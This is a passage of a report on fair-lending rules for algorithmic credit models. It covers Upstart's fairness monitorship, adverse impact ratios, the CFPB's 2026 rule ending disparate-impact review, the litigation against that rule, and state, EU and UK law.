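The most detailed public test of a commercial credit model was of Upstart's. According to Kumar and colleagues, the CFPB agreed in 2017 not to take enforcement action over the model in return for regular information about the company's lending. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart's use of education data could disadvantage graduates of colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings but reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint an independent monitor. They chose Relman Colfax, the law firm that represented the homeowners in the Emigrant case.

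Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where a large majority of students belonged to one racial minority ranked the same, on average, as other colleges.

The monitor found no sign that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin or sex, but it could not rule out that combinations of variables acted as proxies inside the model. Differences in interest rates were below its threshold for concern. But the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the level at which the monitor required a search for alternatives. The public reports do not give the exact ratio.

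The monitor then tried many combinations of variables and training settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares two of the resulting models with Upstart's own.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
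| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's model predicts perfectly, which makes any alternative look worse. The monitor thought Model 2 was likely a viable alternative but would not have recommended Model 4. Upstart had updated its model by then, so the monitor recommended that Upstart run the same search on future versions.

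Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how to judge an alternative's accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that Upstart's model has errors of 470, 490, 500, 510 and 530 on five test samples, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. Upstart's model averages 500, with a standard error of 10. The monitor would accept the alternative because its average, 505, is between 490 and 510, where the average for Upstart's own model might easily have fallen. Upstart would compare the models sample by sample and reject the alternative because it is worse on every one.

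Upstart's test is better at showing which model is more accurate, because it cancels out differences between the samples, but it does not show whether a 5-point difference matters to the business. The monitor's approach is meant to answer that, but its tolerance depends partly on how much testing the lender does. The range for Upstart's model was 10 points either way with five test samples and would have been about 5 points with fifteen. A limit based on expected profit would measure the business effect more directly, but could be stricter. Model 2 would fail a 2% limit on lost profit, by the monitor's estimate.

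The monitor also argued that small differences in accuracy may disappear once a model is in use. In one experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used for training but only 0.4 points worse on later ones. However, the monitor had chosen the model's variables using data that included the later period, which may have made the model look better than it was.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the threshold of 0.90. The company also said it had developed a search based on adversarial debiasing, which it planned to use mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not check how well the search worked. It warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt a fairer model, because the original was built to maximise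 accuracy.

### Do these tests measure equal opportunity?

Both the adverse impact ratio and the standardised mean difference ignore repayment, so they are closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity or equalised odds. Caro and Nelson observe in *The Arity of Disparity* (2024) that traditional searches for less discriminatory models focus on this kind of parity.

Choosing a model by its adverse impact ratio alone can hurt creditworthy people. Suppose a third model approves 90 people from A's third band, of whom 70 repay, and 110 from B's, all of whom repay. It earns the same 6,000 as Model X and has a slightly better ratio, 0.48 instead of 0.46. But A's true positive rate falls from 53.1% to 52.8%, and 12 more of A's borrowers default. The Upstart monitor guarded against this by rejecting alternatives whose risk predictions were meaningfully less accurate for a protected group.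 That rule is related to equalised odds but does not require equal error rates.

One lender in the interview study compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and treated the model as low-risk if it did not widen the difference. This is a rough check of calibration. The score in the two-group example would pass it, even though the lender in that example refuses most of the applicants in group A who would repay.

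### Why lenders do this work

Interviewees said they worried more about government examinations than about lawsuits. Financial regulators can inspect a lender's fair-lending work without first receiving a complaint or suspecting discrimination. A lawyer said their firm documented its searches mainly "to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam". Staff also used news of settlements with other lenders to persuade colleagues to do more.

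Examinations did not ensure that lenders searched seriously for less discriminatory models. Regulators gave little guidance on which measures to use or how much accuracy to give up, so some firms experimented with better methods while others did the minimum. In the files they prepared for examiners, lenders typically described the model, its variables and its test results, and explained why they had adopted or rejected any alternatives. An engineer said many institutions mainly wanted a credible record of having searched.

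Because examinations drove so much of the work, a change in regulators' priorities could weaken it without any change in the law. Before the 2026 rule, the CFPB said in a memo that it would not pursue bias assessments based only on statistical evidence. Black and colleagues conclude that this essentially ended its disparate-impact reviews.

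## Who can still hold a lender liable for disparate impact?

In the United States, a lender's liability for disparate impact depends on the type of loan, the state and who brings the claim. Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing these claims, which leaves borrowers, non-profit groups and state officials to bring them. They have a firm legal basis for claims about mortgages. For other loans, they must rely on state law or persuade a court that the CFPB has misread ECOA.

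| Law | Loans covered | Federal agencies | Others who can bring a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA | All | No longer accept these claims | Borrowers, if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and other loans tied to a home | Could bring claims, but give priority to intentional discrimination | Borrowers and non-profits |
| State law | Varies | None | State officials and, in some states, borrowers |

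### The federal rule of April 2026

The CFPB issued its rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. The old Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an effects test for credit. Under the new text, which NCLC reprints, ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" in deciding whether a lender has discriminated.

The rule stems from Executive Order 14281, which President Trump issued on 23 April 2025. The order directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The CFPB published its proposal that November and allowed 32 days for comments. It received more than 60,000 and made no substantial changes.

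The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the ban now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate and no longer covers statements that merely create a negative impression. NCLC points out that the old official commentary also covered "acts or practices", such as targeted advertising. A lender that never advertises in Black neighbourhoods is therefore harder to challenge under Regulation B, though the Fair Housing Act still applies to its mortgages.

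### Can a lender discriminate by accident?

ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and the other protected characteristics. The CFPB decided that these words are best read as covering only intentional discrimination, and that it therefore did not need to consider the Act's purpose.

The fullest argument for this reading is in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). The office, part of the Justice Department, wrote the opinion for the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces ECOA. It starts from the test in the Supreme Court's 2015 Texas housing case, under which an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to people's motives, and if covering disparate impact fits the law's purpose. ECOA lacks the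 catch-all phrase about results found in the housing and employment statutes that pass this test, such as the ban on "otherwise" making a home unavailable because of race.

The office finds no support for disparate-impact claims elsewhere in ECOA or its history. Some exemptions in the Fair Housing Act would be pointless if that Act covered only intentional discrimination, but ECOA's exemptions mostly permit deliberate acts, such as asking an applicant's age. The Supreme Court inferred that Congress approved of disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act because all nine federal appeals courts that had considered the question had accepted them by the time Congress amended that Act in 1988. No appeals court had squarely accepted such claims under ECOA when Congress amended it in 2010, and the office says none has since.

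The *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed by the non-profit National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), gives the contrary reading. It relies partly on the 1976 Senate report that named *Griggs* as a guide, a 1994 statement in which eight federal agencies accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, and two failed bills from the 1990s that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. NFHA also argues that the phrase "on the basis of" refers to effects, because the Supreme Court used it that way in *Griggs*.

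This last point is weak because, in the passage NFHA quotes, the phrase is the Court's own, and the employment statute at issue also had a catch-all clause. Failed bills prove little either, since Congress can reject a bill for many reasons. The Office of Legal Counsel uses one to argue the opposite, noting that Congress dropped a broader definition of discrimination from the Senate's 1974 version of ECOA. The Office also discounts the 1976 report because the amendments that year added protected groups without changing the words "discriminate against".

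A better argument for the plaintiffs comes from the Texas case. The Fair Housing Act's section on home loans forbids discriminating against any person because of race in making a loan available or in its terms. This section has no catch-all phrase and reads much like ECOA, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the Court carried over the catch-all phrase from the neighbouring section on sales and rentals, and that ECOA has no section containing such a phrase. That reading is plausible because the Court said little about the lending section, but another court could read the ruling differently. The office knows of no court that has applied the 2015 test to ECOA.

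The office took a milder position in 2018, when it informally told the CFPB that it was reasonable to read ECOA as covering disparate impact. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so the office did not have to decide which reading was best.

### Why the rule does not end private suits

The Supreme Court abolished that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A court hearing a borrower's claim must now decide for itself what ECOA means and can reject the CFPB's view. But the ruling also weakens plaintiffs' position, because the agencies' earlier support for disparate impact does not bind courts either. Several lower courts had accepted disparate-impact claims by relying on past agency interpretations or legislative history, with little analysis of the statute's text.

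Even if a court sided with the borrower, the lender might have another defence, because ECOA protects lenders from liability for anything they do in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule or interpretation. A lender could argue that it relied on the 2026 rule when it stopped looking for disparate impact. The borrower could reply that the rule permits lenders to ignore disparities but does not require them to use any particular model, so the lender's use of its model is not "conformity" with the rule.

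Borrowers have five years to sue under ECOA, so someone refused a loan in December 2026 could still bring a claim in 2031, when the CFPB may have different leaders. Banks also have to consider that later regulators may look back at this period, according to Bank Director's *AI Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance*.

Appeals courts have had chances to settle the question. In *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union*, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the Fifth Circuit to hold that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The court ruled for the lender on 4 August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026) reports only that the trial court had not abused its discretion in granting summary judgment (a decision without a trial). The Fifth Circuit probably did not adopt the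 Chamber's broader position, since the Chamber would likely have reported that.

### The suits against the rule

Plaintiffs in two lawsuits have asked federal courts to strike down the 2026 rule. NFHA filed the earlier suit in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026, with the non-profit Rise Economy and two companies that test lenders' models for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI. Besides the argument about ECOA's text, these plaintiffs say that the CFPB did not properly analyse the rule's costs, gave people too little time to comment and skipped a required review of the effects on small businesses. They also argue that the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, has no lawful authority to hold the post.

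The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, so lenders have been subject to it since July. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that Judge Beryl Howell will decide the case on written arguments, the last due on 12 January 2027. According to the same publication, the losing side is expected to appeal and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well reject disparate-impact liability under ECOA.

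The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the other suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. The Legal Defense Fund and the National Consumer Law Center represent them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The plaintiffs challenge the same three changes as the earlier suit: the end of the effects test, the narrower ban on discouragement and the limits on special purpose credit programmes. Because the two cases are in different circuits, they could produce conflicting rulings.

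The court's reasoning will matter as much as the result. If a court strikes down the rule because the CFPB did not follow required procedures, the effects test returns to Regulation B, but lenders can still argue in later cases that ECOA does not support it. A ruling that ECOA itself covers disparate impact would help borrowers much more, while a ruling that it does not would hurt them even in cases that don't involve the CFPB.

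BLDS and SolasAI say they have already lost work as lenders respond to the rule. Their complaint is an early sign that some lenders are testing less, but it is not independent evidence because both have an interest in making the claim.

### The Fair Housing Act route for mortgages

Mortgage borrowers can bring disparate-impact claims without ECOA, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. NCLC notes that the Act also covers second mortgages, home-equity credit lines and home-improvement loans. It does not cover car loans or credit cards.

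The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) could make these claims harder to argue, but it cannot abolish them by regulation. HUD (2026) published a proposal on 14 January to remove its 2013 disparate-impact rule, and still called it a proposal in a later notice. If HUD removed the rule, the Act and the 2015 decision would remain, but courts would lose an official version of the three-step test and might disagree more often about who has to prove what.

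HUD now also gives priority to claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Enforcement of disparate-impact claims therefore depends heavily on private groups that investigate complaints. Glover (2026) reports in *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* that on 26 August 2026 a federal judge blocked a HUD plan to withdraw grants from more than 100 of these groups.

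In one current case, Laquita Oliver and eight other applicants sued Navy Federal Credit Union over its mortgage algorithm after CNN reported racial gaps in its approval rates for conventional mortgages. The trial judge dismissed their claims of intentional discrimination because they had not alleged enough facts to suggest intent, but let their disparate-impact claims continue. On 9 February 2026, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, revived part of their attempt to sue on behalf of other applicants.

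The appeals court barred the applicants from suing for damages as a class because they lived in different states, wanted different loans and had different losses, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal’s mortgage lending practices* (2026). But it let them seek a court order on behalf of the class because they alleged that the same underwriting algorithm had assessed them all. A dissenting judge thought their description of the algorithm was too vague and noted that the gaps varied between groups and types of loan.

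If other courts agree, automation could make a lender easier to sue, because applicants scored by the same model have at least that in common, while those refused by a hundred different loan officers may have little in common. But the remedy would be an order to change the model, and applicants who wanted compensation would probably have to sue individually.

### What federal bank examiners still check

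Three federal bank supervisors dropped disparate impact in the summer of 2025, before the CFPB had even proposed its rule.

- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, no longer examines disparate-impact risk or a bank's own procedures for assessing it, according to Banking Dive. It still analyses mortgage data for signs of disparate treatment.
- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) now looks for discrimination "only through evidence of disparate treatment", as OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025) reports.
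- The National Credit Union Administration has removed disparate-impact reviews from its examinations of federally insured credit unions, according to Reg Report's *‘Disparate impact’ being written out of NCUA exam, supervision processes* (2025).

Lenders did much of their testing with examiners in mind, so these changes may affect practice more than the change to Regulation B does. Group statistics remain relevant. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a disparity can sometimes suggest intentional discrimination, and an examiner who finds that a bank refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same score and debts has reason to ask why. In the two-group example, however, the examiner would find no such disparity, because the lender treats everyone in a score band alike.

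Examiners and researchers will also have less data on small-business lending. In May 2026, the CFPB cut back a separate reporting rule for these loans and removed the requirement to report prices and reasons for refusal.

### State law and the Earnest settlement

By NCLC's count, every state except Mississippi has a statute against credit discrimination. Not all of these statutes cover disparate impact, but state courts interpreting them do not have to follow the CFPB's reading of ECOA. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair-housing law in May 2026.

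On 17 September 2026, attorneys general from 14 states issued guidance on civil-rights law that covers lending. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that they promised to keep enforcing both federal and state protections. Guidance creates no new duties, but it warns lenders in those states not to treat the federal retreat as permission.

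States have less power to inspect national banks than other lenders. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a state attorney general can sue a national bank to enforce state fair-lending law but cannot demand its records as a bank examiner can. A state may therefore have to go to court before it can see how a national bank's model works. This limit does not apply to online lenders that are not banks.

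One of them was Earnest, a student lender that settled with the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, for $2.5 million in July 2025. Campbell alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. One input was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which she said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest had also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.

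Scoring applicants by their college's default rate has the same weakness as scoring them by zip code. Two graduates with identical incomes and payment records get different scores because of what other students at their colleges did. Earnest agreed to adopt written policies for its models, test the models and report to Campbell's office. No court ruled on the allegations, so the settlement binds only Earnest. Still, Campbell could also rely on the state's consumer-protection law. The settlement therefore shows that a state can make a lender test for disparate impact without waiting for a federal court to interpret ECOA.

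### New Jersey's rule

New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact regulation in December 2025 under its Law Against Discrimination. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, has asked a federal court to strike the regulation down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

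This is true of some ways to narrow a gap. In the two-group example, lowering the threshold for A alone would be disparate treatment. But the lender could choose Model Y, which uses bank-account records to narrow the gap, earns as much as Model X and scores everyone the same way.

The association could reply that a lender who picks Model Y because it narrows the gap has still made a race-conscious choice. This is a real worry because the new Regulation B bans proxies chosen to help a group. Bank-account records that predict repayment equally well within A and within B are hard to call a proxy, so a lender that kept evidence of this could probably satisfy both laws. It would have much more trouble defending a variable that added little predictive power and mainly raised approvals in A.

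The argument extends beyond New Jersey. It would apply equally to disparate-impact claims under the federal Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court allowed despite similar fears.

### State AI laws

State AI laws have so far added little to these duties. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered lending and would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on notices, explanations and human review, which is due to take effect in January 2027. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions, including lending decisions, but they exempt personal data subject to federal financial-privacy law, which covers much of what a lender holds.

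### The European Union

EU law calls disparate impact indirect discrimination. Under the 2000 Race Equality Directive, it occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". A 2004 directive applies the same idea to women and men. Both directives cover services offered to the public, including loans.

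EU law differs from US law mainly in the burden of proof. A US plaintiff normally has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In the EU, once the facts suggest discrimination, the lender has to justify its practice and show that it was necessary. In the example, an applicant in A could point to the gap in approval rates, and the lender might then have to explain why it did not collect rent data.

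European authorities have acted against credit scores, although the best-known case involved direct discrimination. In 2018, Finland's equality tribunal ruled on a lender's refusal to give a man credit for an online purchase. The lender had scored him on statistics about his sex, age, first language and place of residence, without assessing his own finances. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal ordered the lender to stop and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

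Data-protection law protects individual applicants without requiring anyone to compare groups. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that had scored a woman whom a lender then refused. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such a decision is lawful only on limited grounds, such as the person's explicit consent, and usually gives the person a right to human review.

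The new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, contains a similar right. If a lender assesses an application automatically, the applicant can ask for a human to explain the assessment and review the decision. The directive bars lenders from using data from social networks, or sensitive data such as health records, to judge creditworthiness. It also forbids discrimination in access to credit on any ground in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age and disability, but permits different conditions when objective criteria justify them. Mortgages fall under a separate directive.

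The AI Act comes closest to requiring the kind of testing that US lenders have done. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and, where appropriate, tell lenders how well the system performs for particular groups. Lenders must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

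European lenders rarely hold data on ethnicity, which privacy law treats as sensitive. The Act also lets developers use such data to find and correct bias if they have no other effective way to do so and follow strict safeguards.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination by lenders unless the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that claimants do not have to explain why a rule disadvantages their group. That case concerned a civil-service test that older and ethnic-minority candidates failed more often for reasons nobody could identify. Someone challenging a credit score would therefore not have to show what lowered their group's scores, which is an easier standard than the strict causation tests some US courts apply. Age is a partial exception, because financial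 firms may use it when they have relevant evidence about risk.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates consumer lenders, also requires them to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others from the same product. This requirement is part of its Consumer Duty, in force since 2023. Lenders choose which groups to compare and which measures to use.

### What each regime requires lenders to measure

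None of these regimes sets a numerical limit on the gap between groups, and they direct lenders to different figures. The last column shows what each regime would reveal about the lender in the two-group example at its usual threshold.

| Regime | What the lender measures or has to justify | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA under the 2026 rule | Whether similar applicants get the same decision | No difference within any score band |
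| Fair Housing Act and state disparate-impact laws | The effect of a practice on each group, if someone challenges it | Approval rates of 30% and 70% |
| EU and UK indirect discrimination | The disadvantage to a group, and whether the practice is necessary or proportionate | The same approval rates |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Bias in the data and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | Correct decisions for 59.5% and 75.5% of applicants |
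| UK Consumer Duty | Whether groups of customers get different outcomes | Default rates of 11.7% and 9.3% among borrowers |

Overall accuracy differs between the groups even though the score is calibrated, so a developer who reported only accuracy could make such a score look defective. Reporting only calibration would show no difference between the groups. Neither measure shows the gap in true positive rates, and no regime in the table specifically requires a lender to calculate that gap.
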